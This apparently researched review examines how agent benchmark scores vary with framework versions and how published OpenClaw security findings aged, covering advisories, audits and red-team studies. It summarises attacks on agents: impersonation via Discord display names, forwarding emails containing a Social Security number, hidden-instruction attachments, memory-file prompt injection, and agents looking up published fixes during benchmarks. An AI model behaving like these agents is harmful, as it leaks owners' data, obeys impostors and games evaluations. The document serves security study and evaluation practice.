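Switching to another framework is a bigger change than installing an update, but comparisons between frameworks give a sense of how large the effects can be. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. The model scored 45.9% in a standard framework called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The scores of six leading models tested in SEAL were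 all within 4.9 points of each other. These figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a vendor of coding tools. Because different teams built the frameworks, the figures don't show which feature made the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They built three versions of a framework and ran each one twice with each of three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest version did not retry failed tool calls or shorten the history. The most elaborate one did both, checked its own work at every step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the simplest version to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one version changed them by 2.5 to 5 points.

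They conclude that the framework often influences performance more than the model does. Their design favours that result, however, because they chose models of similar ability and frameworks that differed greatly. The ranking of the models also changed in six of their nine comparisons between frameworks, but some of those reversals could be due to chance. If their runs were about as noisy as those in the Qwen Code experiment, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, as large as some of the gaps between the models.

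Liu and Han found much smaller effects in October 2026 when they compared three frameworks that people actually use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework whose only tool is a command shell. They ran seven models in each framework on the 45 hard tasks and four of those models on 447 others, repeating many of the runs. On the hard tasks, switching frameworks changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. Switching models changed 26%.

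No framework was best for every model. On the larger set, eight of the twelve differences between two frameworks could be shown to be less than 5 points. With Qwen3.8-27B, however, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, probably because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best on the hard tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

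Repeated runs also prevented a false finding. In the second run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. The gap had been 0.2 points in the first run, and with both runs combined it was no longer significant.

Xiao also compared OpenClaw with two other frameworks, IronClaw and NanoClaw, using the same 68 scenarios and four models. For a single model, results varied between frameworks by up to 0.0716 in score and 13 scenarios in strict reliability, somewhat more than between the four OpenClaw releases. Again the best framework depended on the model. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5-Turbo did best in NanoClaw, while Qwen3.6-Plus did best in IronClaw and worst in NanoClaw.

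*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the rankings on 22 benchmarks would stay the same under different test conditions. It measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model in a particular framework, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone, depending on the benchmark. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the figure for models by less than 0.1, because the main limitation is how few frameworks each benchmark covers. The high figures for complete systems apply only while the system stays the same, so they do not show how a framework's next release will perform.

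### Why the comparisons disagree

In these studies, a change of framework can move a result by 10 points or more, which could mean that old scores are nearly useless. But most differences are no larger than those between repeated runs, so old scores may still be roughly right.

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Effects are largest when one framework lacks something important or works badly with the test. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built their simplest framework without basic error handling. Liu and Han describe an earlier study in which one framework scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Established frameworks mostly have the basics, and a typical release changes only part of the framework. The smaller estimate is therefore the better guide for a strong model in an established framework. On the larger task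 set, Claude Opus 5.5's scores in all three frameworks were within about 2 points of each other.

A release with a serious fault is the exception. Version 0.0.11 of Qwen Code and the shortened replies in OpenCode show that one bug can have a larger effect than months of ordinary changes. An average across releases would be a poor estimate of how the faulty one performs.

Costs vary more than success rates. The most expensive framework in Liu and Han's experiment cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. These differences and the increases in Qwen Code and Claude Code suggest that old resolve rates are often still fair estimates, but old token or cost figures probably aren't.

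Other parts of the configuration can matter more than the framework. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix on GitHub in 71% of attempts. Of the scored attempts with such a lookup, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded these runs and blocked web access. A reader who knows the model and framework version but not the network settings could badly misjudge such a result.

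### Reporting the framework version

Researchers on both sides of this disagreement want test reports to describe the framework. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ask researchers to report its version and control for it when comparing models. Zhang and colleagues propose accompanying each score with a "Harness Card" that lists the agent's tools, time limits, permissions and retry rules, and describes how the framework shortens the history and checks the results. Xiao proposes reporting every score with the framework's name and exact version, and the versions of the scoring code and any software that connects the framework to the benchmark.

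Readers need a framework's version as well as its name to tell whether a result still applies to the copy they use. Zhang and colleagues list the 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 under "Claude Code" with no version number. Liu and Han list every version they ran. Their main tests used Claude Code releases between 2.1.259 and 2.1.280, because Anthropic kept publishing new ones during the experiment.

Liu and Han add that anyone who reports a difference between frameworks should also report a repeat run and name the model. The same applies to differences between versions. Without a repeat run, readers can't tell whether a new release is worse or scored lower by chance.

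### What the sweeps leave out

The sweeps are narrow. The Qwen Code experiment used 50 bug reports from Python projects and one model, which resolved fewer than a third of them. On 391 of the easier tasks in the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 passes between 93% and 95%, depending on the framework. Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that a model that strong might cope with a cluttered prompt that would confuse a weaker one. It also has little room left to improve on these tasks. The OpenClaw sweep tested four models but only four releases, about a month apart, although the project publishes several a week. It would miss a fault that appeared and disappeared between two of the tested releases.

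Benchmark tasks also start in a new session and usually end within minutes or hours, whereas people return to the same session for days. The Claude Code bug that erased old reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, so a sweep with a ten-minute limit per task could not have triggered it.

The biggest gap is security. Neither the Qwen Code nor the Claude Code tests included attacks. Xiao's scenarios come closer, since 17 of the 68 deal with safety. In one, a supplier's attachment contains hidden instructions to read secret files, turn off auditing and send a message to a private channel. But Xiao gives only the total score and the strict count for each release, so a release that failed more of the safety scenarios could still have kept its score by doing better on the others. Many security flaws would not affect scores on such a test. For example, a framework may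 fail to recognise a dangerous command written in an unusual way, but an agent doing ordinary work may never write such a command, so fixing the flaw would not change its score.

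## What vulnerability records show about the ageing of security findings

The version sweeps left security mostly untested. Public vulnerability records partly fill that gap because each entry links a flaw to particular versions. OpenClaw has an unusually long record, and several groups counted its known flaws at different dates in early 2026. Comparing their results shows how quickly each one went out of date.

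### How an advisory covers a range of versions

GitLab's public advisory database has an entry for an OpenClaw flaw that could put sensitive information into data the program sends out. The entry lists the affected versions (all before 2026.2.1), the fixed version (2026.2.1), the severity (7.4 out of 10, or "high") and the type of weakness. It also links to the code change that fixed the flaw.

The end of the range of affected versions is usually easier to establish than the beginning. Maintainers know which release contains their fix, but they would have to search through old code to find the release that introduced the flaw. Many advisories therefore cover every version before the fix, which may include early versions that never had the flaw. Others also give a starting version. *openclaw path hijacking bypass in tools exec safebins allowlist validation*, an entry from the vulnerability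 data publisher VulnCheck, covers versions from 2026.1.21 up to, but not including, 2026.2.19.

OpenClaw's maintainers publish their advisories on GitHub. A flaw can also receive a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that many security tools and news reports use. The advisory and the CVE entry often appear at different times, and a flaw can have one without the other.

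### OpenClaw's advisories in February and April 2026

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted OpenClaw's advisories by the part of the software at fault, first for 190 advisories in February 2026 and again for the 470 filed by 15 April.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | Share | April | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging services | 35 | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
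| Command-approval rules | 46 | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls, including files and browser | 40 | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 0% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 0% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.2% |
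| Total | 190 | 100% | 470 | 100% |

In February, the command-approval rules, which decide which commands an agent may run, had more advisories than any other part of the framework. By April they were third, behind the gateway and the messaging connections. Of the 280 advisories added between the two dates, 165 (59%) were for the gateway and the messaging connections, and 31 (11%) were for the command-approval rules. If the new advisories had been distributed in the same proportions as in February, about 68 would have been for these rules.

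The number of flaws found in the rules rose by two thirds, so the rules had not necessarily become safer. An auditor who wrote in February that the rules had many flaws would still have been right in April, but one who called them the largest source of flaws would not.

Three parts that had no advisories in February had six in total by April. Suwansathit and colleagues had listed these parts as possible points of attack before anyone reported a flaw in them.

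The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 between 31 January and 16 February, about 4 a day. Another 150 followed by the end of February, about 12 a day, while the maintainers were still merging the first repairs. Between 1 March and 15 April there were 247 more, about 5 a day. The researchers attribute the third wave partly to the growing number of people examining the code. The February ranking could therefore reflect where the first auditors looked as much as where the flaws were.

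Part of the paper, which is dated April, went out of date while the researchers were writing it. The overview lists 121 advisories for the gateway, seven of them critical and 47 high-severity, but a later chapter still gives the February figures of 40 advisories, 13 of them high-severity. The chapters on messaging and plugins also use the old counts.

### Causes that stayed the same

Suwansathit and colleagues found that the underlying causes changed much less than the ranking. One cause, behind thirteen advisories, was how OpenClaw identified people. An owner can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. For several messaging services, the code compared that list with a sender's display name or username, which can change, as well as with the permanent account number. The developers of each connection made this mistake separately. For Telegram, one of OpenClaw's automated tests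 confirmed that the program accepted usernames. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result.

Another cause was OpenClaw's practice of judging a command by its text. The maintainers repaired three separate bugs of this kind between 22 and 24 February. The researchers trace both problems to OpenClaw's design, in which each part determines separately whom and what to trust, so a repair to one part leaves the others unchanged.

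Their close reading of the code mostly concerns flaws from February, so it is weaker evidence about the 280 advisories that followed. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It covers four types of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs such as OpenClaw. An advisory counts as a recurrence if its flaw affects a version released after maintainers had fixed another flaw of the same type in the same package. Of the 56 OpenClaw advisories from 2026 in the data, 50 were recurrences, which is nearly all that could be, since the first advisory of each type can't qualify.

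A recurrence is another flaw of the same type, not necessarily the same bug. Half of the recurrences in AI agents and tools came within 11 days of the previous advisory, compared with a median gap of 2.8 years in other libraries. An audit's finding that a type of flaw has been fixed in an agent framework may therefore need rechecking within weeks, although closer scrutiny of popular projects could also explain the short gaps.

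### Why the published totals differ

Other counts of OpenClaw's advisories range up to 602, and they differ mainly because they were made on different dates. The security company CertiK gives more than 280 in its *openclaw security report* (2026). Peter Steinberger, the project's founder, gives 535 in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 602 when they collected advisories to test a tool that searches source code for flaws.

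| Cutoff date | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 190 | Advisories in Suwansathit and colleagues' first count |
| Before 18 March | Over 280 | GitHub advisories since November 2025 |
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories since 31 January |
| 30 April | 535 | Published advisories since 10 January |
| 30 April | 1,309 | All reports since 10 January, including rejected ones |
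| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories since 31 January |

All of these figures except the 1,309 reports fit a single growing series. The total rose by almost seven a day from mid-March to mid-April, and by just over four a day after that. At either rate, each figure was out of date within a day of its cutoff. New notices were still arriving in the autumn, when OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), dated 26 September, recorded a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's Slack plugin. Because OpenClaw has been moving functions from the core program into plugins, users now have to check the versions of both.

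What a count includes can affect it even more than its date. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a blog post fiercely critical of the project, cites 413 CVE records as of 6 May, when there were between 535 and 602 advisories. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public trackers had more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs by April. CertiK had already counted over 100 CVEs in March, so those trackers must have been far from complete. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept only 446 of their 602 advisories, mainly because they couldn't trace 130 to a specific fix in the code. Afonso and colleagues analysed just 56 because they covered only four types of flaw, each with a working test.

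### Invalid reports and researchers' attention

By 30 April, the maintainers had closed 746 of the 1,309 reports (57%) as invalid and published 535, leaving 28 in neither group. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they published 14 and rejected 95, or 87%, compared with 54% of the rest. Steinberger says many of them treated intended behaviour as a flaw, such as the agent running commands. According to OpenClaw, researchers have a career incentive to file reports against such a well-known project.

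The maintainers judged reports about their own software by their own security policy, under which each agent serves one trusted person and anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools. A company that lets several employees use one agent might care about some of the reports the maintainers rejected. Still, outsiders who examined different material also discarded about half. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), published in October, began with 358 public OpenClaw issues with a security label. After checking them by hand, the researchers kept 180 as concrete reports.

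The published totals also depend on how many people are looking for flaws. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, but the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected begin on 31 January, just as the project became famous. The code probably had flaws before then.

CVE counts can rise even when no one has found a new flaw. According to Socket, a software security company, OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral. VulnCheck, whose customers had asked about them, then offered to assign CVE numbers to 170 that had none. By 6 May, VulnCheck had assigned 376 (91%) of the 413 CVE records in flyingpenguin's count. A chart of OpenClaw's CVEs over time would therefore largely show when VulnCheck assigned the numbers.

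The number of published advisories can also fall because reviewers' priorities change. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that the company published 4,101 reviewed advisories in 2025, the fewest since 2021. The total fell because GitHub reviewed far fewer old vulnerabilities, so the drop is not evidence that open-source software had become safer.

A vulnerability count can be least informative when it is zero. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that isolate code written by AI agents. One of them uses an engine called libkrun, which had no published CVEs. They treated this empty record as missing information and left libkrun out of their ranking on that measure, because they also found no academic study of it and no programme of fuzzing, which is automated testing with unusual inputs.

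Attention alone can't explain OpenClaw's total, though. The maintainers rejected more reports than they accepted, but they still accepted 535 as valid in less than four months. Heavy scrutiny helps explain why people found those flaws so quickly, but not why the flaws existed.

### A claim about version 2026.2.17

In February 2026, SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reported that the latest version of OpenClaw was 2026.2.17 and that there were "no known unfixed CVEs for OpenClaw". Version numbers were based on dates at the time, so this one dated from 17 February.

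Two days later, a researcher's finding became public. It covered every version before 2026.2.19, including 2026.2.17. Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting openclaw package* (2026) describes it as a gap in the rules for commands that OpenClaw treats as safe. The VulnCheck entry mentioned earlier also covers 2026.2.17, as does another that rates a flaw in the handling of iMessage attachments at 8.2 out of 10.

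Installing version 2026.2.19 would have fixed those three, but on 4 March Snyk published a notice about another flaw, in all versions before 2026.2.24. By mid-March, Snyk's *openclaw@2026.2.15 vulnerabilities*, a list for a slightly older version, included at least 39 flaws whose affected version ranges also include 2026.2.17. At least 17 were high-severity, and the maintainers fixed some only in version 2026.3.12. Snyk's list for the newer version 2026.2.21 already contained flaws on 2 March.

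A vulnerability notice that mentions a version does not always apply to it. VulnCheck, for example, describes a flaw in versions "prior to 2026.2.17", which means that 2026.2.17 contains the repair. A search for that version number would find the notice, so users have to read the range of affected versions to know whether the flaw applies to theirs.

SecurityWeek's statement may still have been correct on the day, because it covered only known flaws with CVE numbers. Snyk gives no CVE number for the flaw of 19 February. The CVE records for two other flaws that the maintainers fixed in version 2026.2.19, listed in the public database GCVE (2026), both include an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 19 March. A reader who followed only those records could have kept believing the February statement for a month. SecurityWeek warned in the same article that OpenClaw wasn't automatically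 safe to use, mainly because of old versions and unsafe settings.

### Fixed versions that are still vulnerable

The "fixed version" in an advisory can also be wrong. In an early example reported by SecurityWeek, OpenClaw's developers patched a serious flaw in version 2026.1.29, researchers soon found the patch incomplete, and the developers released another fix in version 2026.1.30.

Afonso and colleagues checked fixes on a much larger scale. For each advisory they obtained a small program that demonstrated the flaw, ran it on the vulnerable version, and then ran it again on the version with the fix. They had a fix to check for 947 advisories, with these results:

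- In 812 cases, the fix blocked the test.
- In 94 cases, the test still succeeded on the version listed as patched.
- In 41 cases, the patched version was no longer available or would not install.

About one fix in ten failed. Some of the 94 advisories may list the wrong version, so the researchers repeated those tests on the newest release of each package. Two packages were still vulnerable, although every advisory for them lists the newest release as safe. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000. The researchers withheld the packages' names while reporting the problem.

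The study covers Node.js packages of all kinds and includes advisories from before 2018, so its one-in-ten figure is not an estimate for agent frameworks. The figure could also be too low, because a fix that passes one test may leave a variant of the flaw open. Anyone relying on an old audit may therefore need to test entries marked "fixed in version X".

Even a successful fix changes the software that the auditor examined. In the same study, the median fix changed 17 to 48 lines of code up to 2022 and 235 lines in 2026, or 112 if each package counts only once. The figures may include unrelated changes in the same release. One repair to OpenClaw's sandbox settings added 691 lines, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. The original audit doesn't cover those lines, which may contain new flaws.

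### Fixes that come before their notices

Maintainers often release a fix before they publish the advisory, or never publish one. Until an advisory appears, the public record doesn't show that older versions have the flaw. Users who install every update are protected anyway, but those who wait for an advisory remain exposed. In an open-source project, attackers can look for the flaw without an advisory by comparing the code before and after the fix.

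Afonso and colleagues found that the median delay between the fix and the advisory fell from 64 days for advisories published in 2021 to between one and five days since 2023. In 2026, developers released 90% of the fixes within the 30 days before the advisory. At most 17% of fixes in any year came after the advisory.

CVE records can take longer. One record on GCVE covers a flaw that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed in version 2026.2.14. The flaw became public on 15 February, but CISA's assessment is dated 9 March. By then, Snyk had published notices for flaws in much newer versions.

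Some vulnerabilities are fixed without a public advisory. A message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project, quotes figures from Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew that maintainers had patched 97. Of those, 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory and nine had neither. Anthropic says that some maintainers shipped a fix without publishing an advisory. The remaining 1,499 or so vulnerabilities had no known fix, so their absence from a public database was no evidence that the software was safe.

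Private disclosure has a similar effect for a time. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws from an outside audit. They are held in private advisories, with fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

### Old versions still in use

Old findings remain accurate for anyone who still runs the version they describe. OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default, so a copy can stay on the same version for months. SecurityWeek warned in February that a "huge number" of people were using old versions, that every version older than 2026.1.30 had known flaws, and that attackers were still exploiting them.

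Nobody has a full count of these copies, but internet scans give an idea of the scale. On 31 January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys found 21,639 publicly reachable copies of OpenClaw. That was one day after the date in the version number 2026.1.30, so many of them probably lacked that version's fixes. Li and colleagues, whose figures on OpenClaw's growth run to late April, report more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. They describe over 30,000 as having material security risks and over 15,000 as open to attack through known flaws. Those 15,000 are only about 3% of the reachable copies, but their owners would learn more from an old advisory than from an audit of the latest release.

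The scans miss copies on private networks, which attackers may still be able to reach through a message or web page that the agent reads. The figures also don't show how many exposed copies were old and how many were current but badly configured.

An up-to-date product can also contain old software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of sandbox engines usually released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but that products built on those engines could take far longer to adopt a new version. One product, Arrakis, had not changed its engine version since 4 February 2025, more than 15 months before the paper appeared. The default engine in the self-hosted version of E2B, another product, was 399 days old. The researchers couldn't determine which engine version E2B's cloud service used, so its customers couldn't tell which of the engine's past advisories still applied to them.

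## Published assessments of OpenClaw and what happened afterwards

Researchers and security companies also published several assessments of OpenClaw as a whole in 2026. Later releases and tests give some idea of which findings lasted.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from anyone's personal files. Each agent had an email account, a command shell and access to Discord, where people other than its owner could give it instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

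The study's website, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which the agents behaved safely. The failures included these:

- An agent called Ash agreed to keep a made-up password secret for a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher then asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email program. It lost access to its mail, and the secret was still recoverable.
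- Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's mail, but forwarded the emails that contained it when a researcher asked for those instead.
- A researcher took the Discord display name of Ash's owner and wrote to Ash in a new channel. Ash accepted the impostor, overwrote its own instruction files and reassigned administrator access.

Ash also rejected at least 14 kinds of prompt injection, including instructions hidden in images and in encoded text.

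Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they happen. They described the system as early-stage, did not claim that its failures were unfixable, and expected its unreliable memory to improve quickly.

OpenClaw changed even during the study. Scheduled jobs often failed until the researchers upgraded the software. The paper dates the upgrade to 10 February, while the website dates it to 8 February. The agent Ash reset its email program on 7 February, before the upgrade, so the incidents come from at least two versions. The paper's appendix describes OpenClaw's settings using the documentation for version 2026.2.9.

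### The dispute over test settings

Peter Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights, broad shell access, disabled guardrails and no sandbox, and had then written up the results as if ordinary users would get the same setup. According to Steinberger, the researchers later added a short acknowledgement to the paper, but the headlines stayed the same. He also repeated the project's position that each agent should serve one trusted person.

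The researchers don't dispute most of this. They call their system "homebrewed" and write that its agents, unlike those in a default installation, had unrestricted shell access, administrator rights in some cases and no limits on tools. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people reach an agent through channels such as Discord.

Steinberger is right that the study doesn't describe a default installation, but his complaint about the sandbox is weaker. In the same post, he advises groups and companies to turn sandboxing on, which suggests it was off by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Register article, reports that a new sandbox for untrusted code was off by default in August.

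The loose shell settings also explain only some of the failures. An agent can forward an email without administrator rights if it can read the mail and takes requests from strangers. The most important setting was therefore who could give the agents instructions. Restricting an agent to taking instructions from one person removes much of that risk but not all of it, because the owner's mail still contains text written by strangers.

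OpenClaw has since moved closer to the use that the researchers tested. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the August release added shared cloud sessions, where several people can work with the same agent. Owners decide who may read, suggest changes or take part directly, but the developers warn that these controls are not a security boundary. The February study is more relevant to teams that share an agent this way than it was to most users when it came out.

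### CertiK's review of known flaws

CertiK, which sells security services, reviewed OpenClaw's design and its already disclosed flaws, using data from before 18 March 2026. Its report therefore covers four months of the project's history instead of one tested version.

CertiK found that OpenClaw's gateway had treated local network access as proof of identity, and that more than 60 flaws had let people bypass the lists of permitted senders on messaging services. The company also reported hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet in 82 countries. It judged careless setup to be at least as dangerous as bugs in the code.

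The company acknowledged that its report could quickly go out of date. It warned that systems like OpenClaw "have not yet reached a stable phase" and told readers to follow its later updates. It advised people without technical knowledge to wait for a more mature version.

CertiK has a commercial reason to stress the dangers, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. Suwansathit and colleagues, for example, found the same kinds of faults in the command and identity checks. But the two groups drew on many of the same advisories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

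The numbers in CertiK's report went out of date fastest. By the end of April, the number of advisories had nearly doubled from its count. Its figure for exposed copies of OpenClaw falls between Censys's January count and the far larger count Li and colleagues reported in April. The three may have counted differently, but CertiK's figure would probably have been far too low by May.

### A test of OpenClaw and five variants

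*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies had built on it. It used 205 attack cases in 13 categories, such as stealing passwords, sending data out and spreading to other machines. Attacks that gathered information about a system and its network succeeded most often, in more than 65% of cases on average.

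The results depended on both the model and the product. In OpenClaw, attempts to send data out never succeeded with GPT-5.4-Mini but succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5. With Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw, a service from Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI.

Some of these differences rest on very few cases. The average category has about 16, so one case changes a rate by about six points, and by more in a smaller category. The 20% figure could be a single success in five attempts. The gap between OpenClaw and KimiClaw is more convincing. Those percentages require at least 12 cases, and with 12, one framework would have had one success and the other eight, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

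The paper's table of tested systems describes each product but gives no version numbers. Version numbers might not help much for the cloud services. For example, KimiClaw's web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent, and Moonshot AI could presumably change the list of blocked terms at any time without the user installing anything.

### The Trail of Bits audit

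In September 2026, OpenClaw announced the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's AI-written summary of the announcement lists 24 confirmed flaws: two high-severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers had already fixed every flaw that needed action, in version 2026.8.1 and in the extended-stable release 2026.7.33.

The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June to help open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the method as AI-assisted research followed by expert human review. Trail of Bits usually offers a project one engineer for one week to examine the areas that matter most to it and write patches as well as reports.

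ClawBeat's summary lists the versions that contain the fixes, but not the version that Trail of Bits examined. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), dated 22 June, reports on the programme's first week, and version 2026.8.1 came out on 30 August, so the auditors probably examined code from between mid-June and the end of August. That code was at least three weeks and perhaps three months old by the time of the announcement.

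The audit was not fully independent of the project. OpenAI supplies OpenClaw with computing for its models, and OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, runs a team at OpenAI. Trail of Bits is a separate company, and a list of 24 flaws does not make OpenClaw look good, but the organisations behind the audit had an interest in its outcome. OpenClaw also wrote the announcement.

### How much of OpenClaw 2.0 the audit covered

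Version 2026.8.1, which contained the fixes, is the release the project calls OpenClaw 2.0. OpenClaw described it as by far the largest update in its history, with over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. The update affected every part of the software, including security. According to TechSpot, it contained roughly half of all pull requests the project had ever merged.

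A standard one-week audit could not have covered that much new code closely. An engineer reviewing pull requests for 40 hours would have had nine seconds for each one. AI tools can read much faster, and Trail of Bits may have spent more than the usual week, since OpenClaw calls the audit "broad". But the auditors could not have examined changes merged after the audit ended.

The other repaired version, 2026.7.33, is based on an earlier release. If it needed repairs, at least some of the flaws the audit found were in code older than OpenClaw 2.0. The audit is therefore probably better evidence about 2026.7.33 than about 2026.8.1, although both contain the fixes.

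Some of the new code in 2.0 handles sensitive information. Pogorelec reports that OpenClaw now keeps conversations in a database, and that the browser app stores part of a transcript unencrypted in the user's browser profile so that it starts faster. The move to a database also makes it harder to downgrade. If someone installs 2.0 for the security fixes, then decides that it has too much unaudited code and reinstalls the previous release, conversations started since the upgrade will not appear.

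### Findings overtaken by fixes

Reports of individual faults went out of date most quickly. *Agents of Chaos* reported that scheduled jobs were failing, but the failures were gone within days, before the study ended. Users who installed OpenClaw 2026.8.1 when it came out had the fixes for the Trail of Bits findings about three weeks before ClawBeat reported on the audit.

CertiK's count of malicious skills is a similar case, because the contents of a marketplace change constantly. Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated checks had wrongly flagged. OpenClaw later brought in NVIDIA and Tencent to help scan skills. CertiK's count is now only of historical interest, but its warning that scanners struggle with harmful instructions in ordinary language may still apply.

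Similar flaws kept appearing after the maintainers had fixed the earlier ones. In March, CertiK reported that sandbox restrictions did not always carry over to child sessions, which an agent starts for part of a task, and that OpenClaw could check one thing and then do another. In the summer, according to ClawBeat, Trail of Bits found permissions that did not carry over between the steps of a request, and checks that did not match the action that followed.

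CertiK, much like Suwansathit and colleagues, blamed the earlier flaws partly on separate parts of OpenClaw having their own checks. The later audit suggests that this problem persisted through many releases. The evidence is inconclusive because mismatches between a check and an action are common in all kinds of software, and ClawBeat describes the flaws only in general terms.

### Findings that depended on settings

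A finding about a risky setting can remain accurate for years for people who use that setting, but a new default can make it irrelevant to everyone else. OpenClaw 2.0, for example, stops a network installation that would expose the agent without authentication. This should reduce the number of new copies with the problem CertiK described, but it doesn't protect exposed copies whose owners never update them.

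Other defaults changed less. In March, CertiK listed disabled sandboxes among the most serious setup mistakes. If ClawBeat's summary is right, a new user in August still had to turn on the sandbox for untrusted code. OpenClaw 2.0 added a store for passwords and other secrets but did not encrypt them on disk.

Part of the test by Wang and colleagues is probably also out of date because of a new default. Some time after the end of April, OpenClaw announced that it now ran OpenAI's models through Codex by default. The maintainers had recommended this arrangement because Codex has its own controls, including one that reviews individual actions. The April results for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini therefore probably describe a setup that new users no longer get unless they choose it. The change would not affect the results for Kimi K2.5 in the same way.

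In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that used Kimi K2.5 returned cut-off answers and an "unknown error" when researchers gave it politically sensitive tasks, such as a news story about a Hong Kong activist. Shapira and colleagues attribute this failure to restrictions imposed by the model's provider. An OpenClaw update would not remove those restrictions, but the agent's owner could avoid them by switching models.

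### Findings about design

Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could probably fix from those that follow from how current agents work. They put prompt injection in the second group. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. CertiK also expected prompt injection to be a long-term threat.

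Later work supports these assessments. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in May. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same model context, including NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside an extra layer of restrictions.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), published in October, reports attacks through the files that hold an agent's instructions, personality, memory and skills. Shapira and colleagues had described most of these files in February, when one of their researchers used a link in the memory of the agent Ash to give it harmful instructions. In the *AutoRedClaw* tests, attacks on OpenClaw had an average success rate above 60%, both for planting instructions and for triggering them later. The rates for NemoClaw were only somewhat lower, at 56.2% for planting and 50.9% for triggering.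 The rate for Claude Code was lower but still above 20%, and Claude Code completed fewer of its ordinary tasks.

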